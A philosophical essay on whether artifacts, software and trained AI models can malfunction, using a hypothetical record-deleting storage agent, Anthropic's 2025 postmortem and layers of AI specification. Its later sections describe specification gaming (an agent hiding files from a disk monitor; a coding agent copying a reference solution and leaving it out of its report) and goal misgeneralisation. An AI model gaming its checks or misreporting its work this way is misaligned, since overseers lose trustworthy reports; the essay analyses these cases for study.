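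*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts a stricter engineering definition of failure from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which a system fails if it can no longer perform a required function or can't perform it "within specified limits". An overheating camera therefore fails if its specification sets a maximum temperature, even though staying cool is not its function. Without such a limit, overheating alone is not a failure. Toyoshima and Jansen start from a looser definition, in which an artifact malfunctions when it doesn't perform its function "in the way it is supposed to". That could also cover unwritten limits, but applying it still requires saying who or what decides how the artifact is supposed to work.

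Whether safety belongs to a camera's function matters a great deal when every copy overheats, but hardly at all when only one does, since that camera is faulty on either view. If staying cool is part of the function, overheating is a dysfunction, which Floridi and colleagues judge by what one can expect of the type. Each camera is as cool as one can expect from a model that overheats, so none of them dysfunctions. To criticise the model, one would have to compare it with other cameras, and that comparison is already part of the definition of type misfunction. This is a better reason for keeping the two kinds of malfunction separate than the length of the list.

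### The agent with the missing rule

The type of storage agent with the missing rule misfunctions only if the loss of records is a typical side effect, the loss gives someone a reason not to use the agent, and a comparable type could do the same job without losing records.

Deleting files is how the agent frees space, so the deletion is not a side effect in the way the camera's heat is. But it is incidental that some of the files had no other copy. Floridi and colleagues describe the harmful effect in a misfunction as "at least in principle unrelated" to proper use, and the loss of a record seems to qualify, because deleting a duplicate file of the same size would have freed just as much space.

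Whether the effect is typical depends on what the disks hold. The agent will destroy the only copy of a file whenever that file is among those that have gone unopened longest on a disk that is over the limit. That could happen every week on a server full of old contracts, but it would never happen on one that holds only backups of other servers.

If the company needs its records, we can easily show that it has a reason not to use the agent. The reason doesn't have to be decisive. A company with a thousand servers might decide that the agent saves enough work to justify the occasional loss, and the agent would still satisfy this condition.

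The failed part variant already contains the comparable type. The agent there keeps disks below 80 per cent full and spares the records when its marking service is running, so the loss in the missing rule variant looks avoidable. But if records with no other copy fill 85 per cent of a disk, no agent can get the disk below 80 per cent without losing some of them, unless the company has other storage to which the agent could move files. Without such storage, the safer agent would have to leave the disk too full and tell somebody. Anyone who wants to prove misfunction should therefore check that ordinary disks contain enough other files to delete.

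If all of this holds, the missing-rule type misfunctions even though every copy does what the specification requires. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone wrote the rule down. This is a considerable advantage over the accounts on which nothing was wrong with this agent because nobody had intended it to spare the records.

The unlearned rule type misfunctions for the same reasons if its function is only to free disk space. Its specification also forbids the deletion, however, so one could make sparing the records part of its function. Every copy then fails at part of its job, and Floridi and colleagues would describe the type as badly designed. In the failed part variant, one agent loses records that normal copies would keep, which looks like a token misfunction caused by a broken component. (Floridi and colleagues deny that a copy of a program can go wrong on its own in this way,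 a claim that de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, trace to two presuppositions about software and the people who make it.)

### One run in ten thousand

Suppose the agent destroys an irreplaceable record only once in every 10,000 runs. We would not normally say that using the agent "typically" does this, so by the definition the type does not misfunction. That conclusion can't be right if the record is valuable enough.

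The word "typically" also fits badly with Floridi and colleagues' own examples. Olympus received 21 reports for about 1.2 million cameras, or about one for every 57,000. CPSC lists two reports for the gas range, or one for every 1,800 sold. Owners surely don't report every hot camera or scorched floor, but these figures don't show that the harm was typical. Floridi and colleagues' informal description of misfunction requires only that the unwanted effect occur "at least occasionally", which fits the recalls much better.

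One way to rescue the definition is to specify the circumstances. Floridi and colleagues imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts every time the user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and then indents the text. Most people will never do this, but the restart is typical for those who do. CPSC's *Hewlett-Packard Company Recalls Digital Cameras Due to Fire Hazard* describes a similarly narrow fault in a real product, a camera in which certain non-rechargeable batteries could overheat when it was connected to an adapter or docking station. About 224,000 of the cameras had been sold in the United States, and the company had received one report of a fire.

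However, any freak accident is typical of its circumstances if one describes them in enough detail. A toaster, for example, will typically injure a person who drops it into the bath they are sitting in. Floridi and colleagues can exclude this case because they count only the effects of normal use. Normal use does include connecting a camera to its own docking station and leaving a storage agent running when a disk fills up with old contracts.

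Describing the circumstances works less well if the agent is a trained model that chooses its actions partly at random. It might leave a record in place 9,999 times and delete it the next time with exactly the same files on the disk, so describing the disk in more detail would not make the deletion typical.

It seems better to treat the risk itself as the side effect. Floridi and colleagues come close to this when they say the overheating camera poses a risk to its user. Every run of the agent then has the same side effect, a one in 10,000 chance of destroying a record, even though most runs destroy nothing. If the company runs the agent once a day on each of 1,000 servers, each server has about a 3.6 per cent chance of losing a record within a year, and the company should expect about 36 losses in total. A manager who looks after one server might therefore call a loss a freak event, even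 though the head of the department would see one every week or two.

The drawback of this reading is that almost every artifact carries a tiny risk of almost every harm, so the word "typically" no longer excludes much. One has to ask instead whether the risk is large enough to be a reason against using the artifact, and whether another design would reduce it. But people already ask these questions about dangerous products, and the questions allow for the size of the harm, so a one in 10,000 chance of deleting a lunch menu is not worth worrying about.

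### When there is no safer design

By the definition, the type doesn't misfunction if no other design could perform the same function without the harm, however terrible the harm is. This is tolerable for a kitchen knife, which has to be sharp, but harder to accept for a machine that regularly kills people and has no safer alternative.

A machine that isn't malfunctioning may still be too dangerous to use, and the reason not to use it is just as strong. Somebody who wants to ban it doesn't need to prove that it is malfunctioning, which makes the verdict somewhat less uncomfortable. Still, "it isn't malfunctioning" sounds reassuring, and a manufacturer could use the phrase to reassure people about a dangerous machine.

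Floridi and colleagues use two different standards for whether a safer design exists. Their formal definition requires only that a comparable type exist "in principle", while their discussion of the car requires one that is available without extraordinary effort. The formal definition implies that petrol cars misfunctioned long before anyone could conveniently drive a clean one, because clean cars were possible all along. But if the alternative must be available, the first product of its kind can almost never misfunction, because no comparable product is on the market yet.

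They address the case of a first product by imagining that the faulty version of Word is the only word processor. They consider comparing it with its own correct specification, but reject this because it just means comparing a faulty program with one that may not exist. They prefer to describe the program more abstractly, by its functional requirements, and ask whether another program could meet them without restarting. This is sensible, but the other program may not exist either, and the only improvement is that the requirements give some guidance about what it would have to do.

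A working repair is much better evidence that harm was avoidable. After the fire, Hewlett-Packard developed new firmware, the software inside the camera, to deal with the overheating batteries. If the firmware works, the same camera with it installed is a comparable type, so nobody has to speculate about whether one is possible.

The choice of description matters as much as the choice of standard. A car can't avoid polluting if it is described as a machine that burns petrol, but it may be able to if it is described as a machine that carries people along roads. Floridi and colleagues treat the petrol engine as fixed when they excuse the car, but they don't treat the missing heat shield as fixed when they criticise the oven, although an oven without a shield can't avoid heating the floor. The obvious reason for the difference seems to be the cost of the alternative. Adding a heat shield is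 a small change to an oven, whereas replacing petrol means changing the engine and every filling station.

The developer of the storage agent could make the same argument. If nobody knows how to train a model that can be trusted never to delete an only copy, the developer could say that some losses are unavoidable for a *trained model* that manages storage. A critic could reply that the company wanted its storage managed and didn't care whether a trained model did it, and that a simple program with a marking service does the job without losing anything. The critic seems to be right, since the definition requires the same function but not the same technology. But if the trained model also does useful things that the simple program can't, the two aren't comparable in utility, and the developer has a case. American courts face a related problem when they decide whether a product had a reasonable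 alternative design.

If the standard is whether less harmful alternatives are available, the verdict on an artifact can change even when the artifact doesn't. Floridi and colleagues noted in 2015 that vehicles with little or no pollution were becoming widely available at comparable cost, and they expected that people might one day regard exhaust fumes as a misfunction. A petrol car could therefore begin to misfunction while parked in a garage, even if none of its parts had deteriorated. They try to soften this conclusion by saying that the evaluation stays the same and only the level of abstraction changes. That seems to understate the change, because new charging stations affect what drivers can do as well as how people describe a car.

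A verdict can reasonably change in this way, as long as one says which date it refers to. Vaesen makes a similar point about quality. A perfectly preserved copy of Microsoft Word from 1983 still prepares documents, but it is a bad word processor by today's standards. Suppose that when the company bought the storage agent, finding out whether a file had another copy meant searching every server for days, and that a year later someone released a tool that did it in seconds. The agent would not have misfunctioned on the day of purchase, but it would a year later. Criticism of the original designers should depend on what was available when they designed the agent, and the managers' decision whether to keep running it should depend on what is available now.

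## Can software malfunction, or is every software fault a design error?

Two undamaged copies of a program contain the same instructions, so if one has a bug, the other does too. A water heater with a cracked seal, by contrast, can come off the same production line as thousands of sound ones. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program can't malfunction. On their view, when something goes wrong, either the hardware has failed or somebody designed the software badly. If they are right, no copy of the storage agent malfunctioned in any of the three variants, including the one whose marking service crashed.

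### Where a computation can go wrong

Their argument builds on an earlier classification of *miscomputation*, which means computation that goes wrong. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, consider a program at several levels. Somebody specifies what it should do, designs an algorithm (a step-by-step method for doing it) and writes the algorithm in a programming language. Then a computer executes the result. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarise the four kinds of error in the classification:

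- A *mistake* is an error of understanding, for instance when a designer misreads what the customer wants. It can happen at any level before execution.
- A *failure* occurs when people have the right idea but express it badly at the next level down, as when a poor algorithm implements a sound specification.
- A *slip* is an error of grammar or meaning in the code itself, such as a typing error.
- An *operational malfunction* is a hardware fault while the program is running.

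Floridi and colleagues use a small program called *factorial* to show where these errors arise. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The program returns 1 if its input is 0. For any other input, it works out the factorial of the next number down and multiplies that by the input. To find the factorial of 5, it must first find the factorial of 4, and so on down to 0, where it can stop counting down and start multiplying.

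| Level | Example of a fault | Result | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | It asks for factorials of all real numbers | From 2.5 the program counts down past 0 without hitting it, and never stops | Mistake |
| Algorithm | It adds where it should multiply | The factorial of 5 comes out as 16 | Mistake or failure |
| Program | A bracket is missing | The code won't compile | Slip |
| Execution | A memory fault changes one binary digit | The factorial of 5 comes out as 121 | Operational malfunction |

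The published program has its own specification flaw. Its specification asks for the factorial of an integer, which allows −1, but −1 has no factorial. Starting from −1, the program counts down to −2, −3 and so on, away from 0, usually until it runs out of memory. More memory wouldn't produce a right answer, even though the crash looks like a problem at the execution level.

The classification depends on how an error came about, and the program's behaviour may not reveal that. Suppose a programmer writing a factorial function types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign. If she believed that factorials are sums, she made a mistake. If she knew better but worked out the rule badly, it was a failure, and if her finger hit the wrong key, it was a slip. The three programs are identical and all return 16. Buda and colleagues set slips aside because modern programming tools catch them, but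 the tools reliably catch only slips that break the rules of the language, and they may miss this one because the plus sign is valid code.

People can also disagree about where an error lies even when they know its history. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) imagines a class discussing the millennium bug, in which old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. One pupil blames a sloppy encoding of a correct specification, which would make the bug a failure. Another calls it a mistake, because nobody expected the programs to still be running in 2000.

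Fresco and Primiero adapt Alan Turing's distinction between *errors of design* and *errors of functioning*. They class mistakes, failures and slips as errors of design, and operational malfunctions as errors of functioning. They count both as miscomputation, but hold that a computing system itself can make only errors of functioning. Malfunction, as philosophers of artifacts usually use the term, is therefore only one kind of miscomputation.

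### The case against malfunctioning copies

Floridi and colleagues reach their stronger conclusion by applying their definitions of dysfunction and misfunction to software. Both definitions measure a token against the standard of its type, and all copies of a program share one design. As long as the hardware works, no copy can perform worse than the others or have a side effect that the others lack. If the hardware fails, the malfunction is in the hardware rather than the program.

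They imagine a program meant to compute x × y that actually computes x + y because of an error in writing it. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7. Most people would call this a broken multiplication program. Floridi and colleagues say that one should judge it as an addition program, because the code fixes what the software's function is, and at addition it is perfect. (A tester who tried only 2 and 2 would think it was perfect at multiplication too.)

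Their real example is a 2008 update for the online game EVE Online. The update used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needed to start. Several thousand computers wouldn't start afterwards. The choice of name was a design error in every copy of the update, so there was no normal copy to compare the others with, and by their definition no copy misfunctioned.

One objection concerns compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. A faulty compiler can mistranslate a correct program, which then fails even though the programmer did nothing wrong and the hardware is sound. Floridi and colleagues reply that in this case the compiler is what malfunctions. Since the compiler is also software, their argument applies to it too, and the fault is a design error by the people who wrote it.

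They do accept that a whole type of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with other types. The version of Word that restarts when someone mixes languages misfunctions compared with its rival OpenOffice Writer, if Writer doesn't restart in the same situation. The two can be compared because both are instances of a *supertype*, an abstract description of what such a program must do. Writer needs all of Word's essential features, although Word may have extra ones. Skype and Word are too different to compare. If the supertype also prescribes the programming language and the kind of machine, there may be no other program to compare Word with, in which case the restart doesn't count as a misfunction.

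Even in these cases, Floridi and colleagues doubt that the malfunction is genuine, because it always results from an error in the design or specification. That is a strange reason, since they had no such doubt about the gas range, whose missing heat shield was also a design oversight. An artifact can still be faulty when its designer is responsible for the fault.

The supertype is also a problem for their treatment of the addition program. If Word can be an instance of the general type "word processor", the addition program can be an instance of "multiplication program", and it would be dysfunctional because it multiplies far less reliably than other multiplication programs. They accept this kind of comparison for the camera model that never takes a picture. They reject it for software because the fault lies in the design, but the camera's fault also lies in its design.

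The appeal to hardware is also weak. When a scratch on a CD-ROM corrupts one instruction, they are inclined to blame the disc. But if someone transfers the corrupted file to an undamaged disk, the program still misbehaves even though the hardware is now sound, and other copies of the program still work. Calling the corrupted file a different program doesn't solve the problem, because by that standard a chipped screwdriver is a different tool and physical artifacts can't malfunction either.

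### Can a computer compute wrongly?

Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, thinks that Fresco and Primiero apply the word "miscomputation" too broadly. In Dewhurst's view, a computer transforms inputs into outputs by the rules it has, so a physically sound computer can't miscompute just because a programmer gave it the wrong rules. If the programmer mistakenly gave it an addition program, it still computes sums correctly. Dewhurst therefore attributes design errors to the programmer and doesn't count them as miscomputations.

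Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends this to hardware faults, which he had previously accepted as miscomputations. An AND gate gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. If its sensitivity changes so that one high input is enough, it behaves like an OR gate and gives some wrong results for the circuit around it. Dewhurst grants that the gate may be a malfunctioning component, but he denies that it miscomputes, because the only rule it can follow is the one set by its physical structure, and it follows the new rule as exactly as the old one. If the whole computer catches fire, it doesn't miscompute either, because it has stopped computing.

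The position is consistent, but it makes correct computation trivial. If a device's rule is whatever its structure makes it do, the device can never break that rule, and nobody learns anything from hearing that it computed correctly. Dewhurst discusses an alternative by the philosopher Chris Tucker, who distinguishes what a system is supposed to do from what its structure makes it do and says that the system miscomputes when the two differ. Dewhurst agrees that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but he would reserve the word "computation" for what the structure makes the system do.

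At that point the disagreement is mostly about words. His more practical argument is that using one name for a programming error and a damaged chip is misleading, because they need different diagnoses and repairs. That's a good reason to distinguish them, but it doesn't show that neither is a malfunction. A broken leg and pneumonia also need different treatments, and both are medical conditions.

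### Complete control and self-containedness

de Haas and Houkes attack the argument of Floridi and colleagues more directly. They claim that it rests on two presuppositions. According to *complete control*, the software engineer determines through the software everything that the machine does. According to *self-containedness*, a piece of software is a unit that doesn't depend on anything outside it. If both were true, a fault in a sound machine could only be the engineer's error.

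They reject complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. They also argue against self-containedness, since many people and activities come between the engineer who writes a program and the machine that runs it. A program's performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

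The objection to complete control is the weaker of the two. A fault that nobody could have found is still a design fault, though its obscurity may excuse the engineers from blame. The objection to self-containedness matters more, because the claim that copies can't differ assumes that their environments don't differ in any relevant way.

Even the factorial program's result depends on the system it runs on. The program is written in C and stores its result as a "long" integer, which has 32 binary digits on current versions of Windows and usually 64 on Linux. The factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, which is too large for 32 binary digits. A Windows copy will typically return 1,932,053,504, while a Linux copy returns the right answer, and neither machine is broken. It is fair to call this a design error, since a careful programmer would have chosen a kind of integer whose size doesn't vary, but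 the error affects only some copies of the program.

One could also say that the Windows and Linux versions are different types. Floridi and colleagues seem to waver on this. They identify a software type with a program compiled for a particular kind of machine, but they also say that the tokens of a type all implement the same underlying program.

The EVE Online bug can be explained differently if software isn't assumed to be self-contained. According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes's interpretation implies that Microsoft's engineers were also to blame, because Windows didn't refuse to delete such an important file. Buda and colleagues object that this only moves responsibility from some software engineers to others. That is true, but the interpretation still weakens the original claim, because the harm came from two designs together and can't be identified from the update's code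 alone. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short announcement of de Haas and Houkes's paper, concludes that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

Petricek describes a better example of one copy going wrong, at the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012 the firm removed an obsolete routine from its software and reused that routine's activation switch for a new routine. It installed the new version on every server except one. When the switch was turned on, the updated servers ran the new routine, but the remaining server ran the obsolete one and issued millions of erroneous trades. The firm lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes.

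No hardware failed at Knight Capital. Reusing the switch was risky, but the plan would presumably have worked if all the servers had received the update. Floridi and colleagues could say that the server that missed the update had a different version of the software, so it was a token of a different type, and that both versions did what their code required. For the firm, however, this was one trading system with one faulty server, and the obvious repair was to make that server match the others.

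### Claude on different chips

AI companies run many copies of the same model at once, often on different hardware, so their services are a good test of whether copies can differ. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some responses from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users the same quality on all three.

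One fault was in the routing of requests. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request had reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there.

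It isn't obvious that any copy of the model malfunctioned in this case. The fault lay in the software that sent requests to servers that weren't set up for them, which is like filling a car with the wrong fuel.

The other two faults are harder to explain away. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on its own TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time sometimes gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious errors. The problem did not affect customers who used the same models through other companies' platforms.

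Around the same time, a change to Anthropic's code exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for TPU chips. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word), leaves out the least likely, and chooses one of the rest at random. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable words. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, leaving out the most probable word. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before and after, and even whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

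So copies of the same model differed, even though Anthropic reports no broken chips. A copy that keeps dropping the best next word is less effective than copies of the same model that work properly, so it seems to dysfunction by Floridi and colleagues' own definition.

They would reply that the malfunction was in the compiler, but they treat physical artifacts differently. When a water heater leaks because a seal has failed, they say both that the seal dysfunctions and that the heater misfunctions. If a heater can malfunction because of a bad seal, it is hard to see why a running copy of Claude can't malfunction because of a bad compiler.

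Alternatively, they could define the type more narrowly, as the model together with a certain compiler, configuration and kind of chip. The copies on the faulty TPU servers would then be a separate type, and every copy of that type would be equally bad. This is somewhat plausible, because each fault affected whole groups of servers rather than a single copy. But if every difference in configuration creates a new type, copies of the same type can never differ, and the claim that software copies never malfunction becomes true by definition. The narrow definition also conflicts with what people expect. Customers asked for Sonnet 4 without specifying a chip or compiler, and Anthropic's own standard promised them the same quality whichever ones were used.

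Somebody still made an error in each case, since people wrote the routing rules, the configuration and the compiler. If "design error" covers every human error in anything a program depends on, then nearly every software fault that isn't a hardware failure is a design error. But an installer's mistake in fitting a water heater's seal would then be a design error too, and nobody concludes from such mistakes that water heaters can't malfunction.

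### When the answers are random anyway

Two copies of Claude can give different answers to the same question even when both are working correctly, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Buda and colleagues ask what miscomputation could mean for a system that produces several outputs from the same input.

Suppose the candidates for the next word have probabilities of 90, 7, 2.5 and 0.5 per cent. Anthropic typically limits the model to the most probable words that together reach a threshold such as 99 per cent, so here the model would choose among the first three and pick the most probable one about nine times in ten. Two copies working correctly would pick different words nearly 18 per cent of the time. If a bug removes the most probable word from the list, the faulty copy can choose only between the other two.

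A single difference between two copies' answers is therefore not evidence of a fault. Detecting a fault requires comparing how often each copy gives good answers. Two copies with the same probabilities are equally reliable even when they disagree, so randomness alone does not contradict Floridi and colleagues. The TPU faults changed the probabilities, which makes them a counterexample.

Copies can also differ when the randomness is switched off. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable word even at zero. Different steps of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision, so they sometimes gave different results for which word was most probable.

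In practice, randomness mainly makes faults harder to notice. Users' complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic admits that its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Similarly, if the storage agent sometimes spares an important record and sometimes deletes it, the company managing it can't tell from one deletion whether that copy of the agent is worse than the rest.

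### What this means for the storage agent

In the failed part variant, Floridi and colleagues would ask why the marking service crashed. If a memory chip failed, the hardware malfunctioned. If the service has a bug, every copy has it and would crash in the same circumstances, so it is a design error. Or an administrator might have installed another program that used up the server's memory, causing the operating system to shut the marking service down. De Haas and Houkes allow for such a case, in which the hardware is sound and the agent's design may be too. It seems right to say that this copy of the agent malfunctioned, since it deleted records that other copies would have kept. Dewhurst could agree that something malfunctioned while denying that anything miscomputed, because the agent still followed its rule of skipping marked files, and no files were marked.

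Everyone in this debate can accept that the missing rule is a design error. For Fresco and Primiero, the mistake is in the specification, because the people who wrote it didn't think through what the company needed. No copy is worse than any other, so the objections to self-containedness don't support calling a single copy faulty. The type can still misfunction by comparison with a safer one. Buda and colleagues are stricter about behaviour that a specification doesn't mention. If people use software in a way its designers never foresaw, Buda and colleagues count the result as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. Extended to the storage agent, this view would make the deletions miscomputations only after somebody had written the rule, although the lost records were just as valuable before.

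In the unlearned rule variant, the specification is right and something below it is wrong, which Fresco and Primiero would normally classify as a failure. But a failure in ordinary software occurs when a person turns a specification into a poor algorithm or poor code, and nobody wrote the storage agent's weights. Floridi and colleagues could treat the agent like the program that adds instead of multiplying, and say that every copy perfectly carries out a design that nobody intended. By that reasoning, no trained model could malfunction, however badly it behaved, because its behavior always follows from its weights.

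Petricek describes a similar dispute about Google Translate, which in 2016 began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia as "Mordor" after learning from the language of Ukrainians angry about the annexation of Crimea. One of his pupils says this was no error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Another replies that its real specification must have been to translate accurately. The storage agent is an easier case, because its developers wrote down the rule it breaks. Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, because its behavior emerges from training, so one should judge it together with its training data and process. On this view, the decision to reward only free space is an error in the design of the whole system, even though every line of the training code may have worked as its programmers intended.

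## What counts as the design of a trained AI system?

When an ordinary program misbehaves, its programmers can look for the line of code that departs from the plan. Nobody writes a trained model's weights, so when the storage agent in the unlearned rule variant deletes a record, there is no faulty line to find. But several things could reasonably count as the agent's specification or design, and they sometimes conflict.

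### Five layers

Developers normally begin with an intention for what the model should do. Many then write a document describing how it should behave, and some companies publish theirs. They also choose a training objective, which is the score that training is meant to raise, and the data or practice environment in which the model earns that score. Training then produces the model's weights. Later, a company that deploys the model gives it instructions for a particular job, usually as text that the model processes before each task.

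Behaviour satisfies the intention if it is what the developers wanted, but this is often hard to check. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) points out that "what a human wants" could refer to one person, a company or all of humanity, and to instructions, preferences or well-being. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant's function as planning and carrying out actions for a user in line with what that user expects, so the assistant should check before doing anything surprising. An assistant that deleted the only copy of a contract without asking would fail at this function even if nobody had mentioned contracts.

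The behaviour document is the closest thing to a specification in the ordinary sense, and a model violates it by doing something it forbids. But a written rule has no effect until somebody uses it in training or includes it in the model's instructions. Constitutional AI, a method Gabriel and colleagues describe, is one way to use rules in training. A language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of rules, and the developers train it on the revisions. The model then compares pairs of answers, and these comparisons provide the reward for further training. The developers of the storage agent did not include their rule in its training or instructions, so the rule had no effect on its behaviour.

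A training objective is a score, so a model can satisfy it to a greater or lesser degree. It applies during training, and there may be no reward at all once the model is in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore distinguishes the training criterion from the instruction given at deployment, and both from whatever objective best describes the model's actual behaviour. For example, rewarding a model for free disk space doesn't prove that it pursues free disk space afterwards.

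A model's weights determine how likely each output is for a given input, so a running copy departs from them only when something interferes with the calculation, as the compiler bug did with Claude. "Exactly as built" describes this layer of the design, and it is true of almost every trained model, whether it behaves well or badly.

The deployer's instructions are easier to violate, but they can conflict with the layers above. If a deployer tells the agent to free space by any means necessary, the agent may be unable to obey without breaking a rule in the developer's document. Some developers address this by stating in the document which rules a deployer may override.

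Suppose the agents in the missing rule and unlearned rule variants are both trained models that were rewarded for free space, and the deployer's only instruction is to keep every disk below 80 per cent full.

| Does deleting the only copy of a record satisfy this layer? | Missing rule | Unlearned rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers wanted | Probably not | No |
| The written specification | Yes | No |
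| The training objective | Yes | Yes |
| The weights | Yes | Yes |
| The deployer's instruction | Yes | Yes |

We therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that an agent "met its specification" until we know which layer the developer means. In the unlearned rule variant, the agent did not meet the written rules, yet a machine learning researcher could make the claim in good faith, because researchers often use "specification" differently. Kenton and colleagues, for example, include the reward function, the training environment and the training algorithm in the specification.

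If we use "specification" and "design" in their ordinary senses, the reward, the data and the training algorithm are the design, and the weights are what the developers built by following it. The weights are also somewhat like a blueprint, since every copy of the model is made from them, but nobody wrote them directly and nobody can read them very well.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

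This way of comparing layers comes from *Building safe artificial intelligence*, a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. The article defines three terms. The *ideal specification* is what the designer intended, the *design specification* is what the designer implemented, and the *revealed specification* is the one that best describes what the system does in practice. Kenton and colleagues use the first two. *Misspecification* is a gap between those two.

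A system's design can differ from the designer's ideal because of the learning method, even when the reward and the environment are exactly right. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Suppose people sometimes interrupt the system while it works, and the designer wants it to behave as though interruptions never happened. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so interruptions don't affect the behaviour the system ends up with. SARSA, another standard method, uses the action that really did follow, so interruptions do affect that behaviour. A designer who picks SARSA by accident will therefore get the wrong behaviour.

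A revealed specification only describes a system's behaviour, so no behaviour can violate it. Dewhurst's view of computation has the same feature. The description is still useful for prediction, as long as one remembers that it is based on the situations people have observed so far.

These three terms are not quite enough for the storage agent. In both variants the developers would have wanted the agent to spare the records but rewarded only free space, so both count as a gap between the ideal and the design specification. The variants differ in the written document, which has no place of its own in the scheme. This omission matters little for training a better model, but a lot for working out which people made the mistake.

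### Specification gaming

Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system exploits a loophole in the objective its designers gave it. Suppose the storage agent's reward depends on a monitoring program that doesn't count files in the temporary folder. During training, the model could learn to move old files there instead of deleting them. The reading would drop to 70 per cent and the model would get its reward, but the disk would be as full as before.

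Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the models and their tests, describes a recent example. A coding agent came across the reference solution in its project's history, used it, and gave the user a tidy report that didn't mention it. The agent could satisfy the grader this way, but whoever set the task presumably wanted to see whether it could solve the problem itself.

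The storage agent with the temporary folder doesn't perform its function at all, since the disk is still full, so Baker's definition of "malfunction" easily covers it. The coding agent may well have delivered working code, but it copied the solution. Baker's definition covers that only if solving the problem independently was part of the intended function. An examiner would care about this, but a customer who just needed working code might not.

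Deleting the only copies is somewhere in between. The agent does free the space, without exploiting a trick in the measurement, but it doesn't account for something the reward left out. People sometimes call this specification gaming, but "misspecified reward" is more accurate.

If the method matters, developers can try to train the method as well as the result. Gabriel and colleagues discuss work on mathematical problems in which people gave feedback on each step of a model's reasoning instead of only on the final answer, and this improved the reasoning. The hope is that the model will then reach good outcomes for the right reasons. They add that nobody yet knows whether a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its answer, so a model could learn to write steps that look sound while getting its answers some other way.

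Gabriel and colleagues also use the word "malfunction" for failures of this general sort. They note that an assistant whose function is to pursue only its user's goals can still malfunction by showing "goal-related failures". Their view conflicts with that of Floridi and colleagues, who would take a program's function from its code. For Gabriel and colleagues, an assistant's function doesn't depend on what its training happened to produce.

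### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong rule even when its reward is correct. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a neural network that has to recognise fire trucks. Every training picture of a fire truck also contains a small horizontal blue line, and no other picture does. A network that looks for blue lines will get every training picture right, so its score doesn't show that it learned to recognise trucks.

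When a system acts on such a rule, researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation*. Gabriel and colleagues describe it as pursuing an undesirable goal because of how the system generalised from a limited set of examples. Suppose the storage agent's developers notice their omission and train a new model, this time with a heavy penalty for deleting an only copy. But on the training disks, the folders named "contracts" contain all the only copies and nothing else, so "spare only copies" and "spare the contracts folder" earn the same reward. If the model learns the second rule, it will appear to work correctly until it reaches a server where the only copies are in a folder named "invoices".

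Similar things happen outside thought experiments. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes medical image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, meaning non-medical information that ended up in the images and happens to correlate with the diagnosis. People usually discover the shortcut only once the classifier starts getting images wrong. The structure is the same as with the folders, though it is a stretch to say that a classifier has a goal.

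Ratti and Zuchowski also discuss a problem that is easily confused with this one, in which a learned rule goes out of date. A system learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough and loss of smell, and then the virus mutates and the usual symptoms change. That system's rule was good for the patients it was trained on, whereas nobody wanted the rule about the contracts folder even when training ended.

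There is some disagreement about whether the developers of the contracts model misspecified anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) has the subtitle "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals", which implies that the specification can be correct and the goal still wrong. Kenton and colleagues, however, count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a form of misspecification, because the designer failed to specify what the system should do there. The disagreement depends largely on whether the training data belong to the specification. If they do, the specification was poor, because every file with only one copy on the training disks was a contract.

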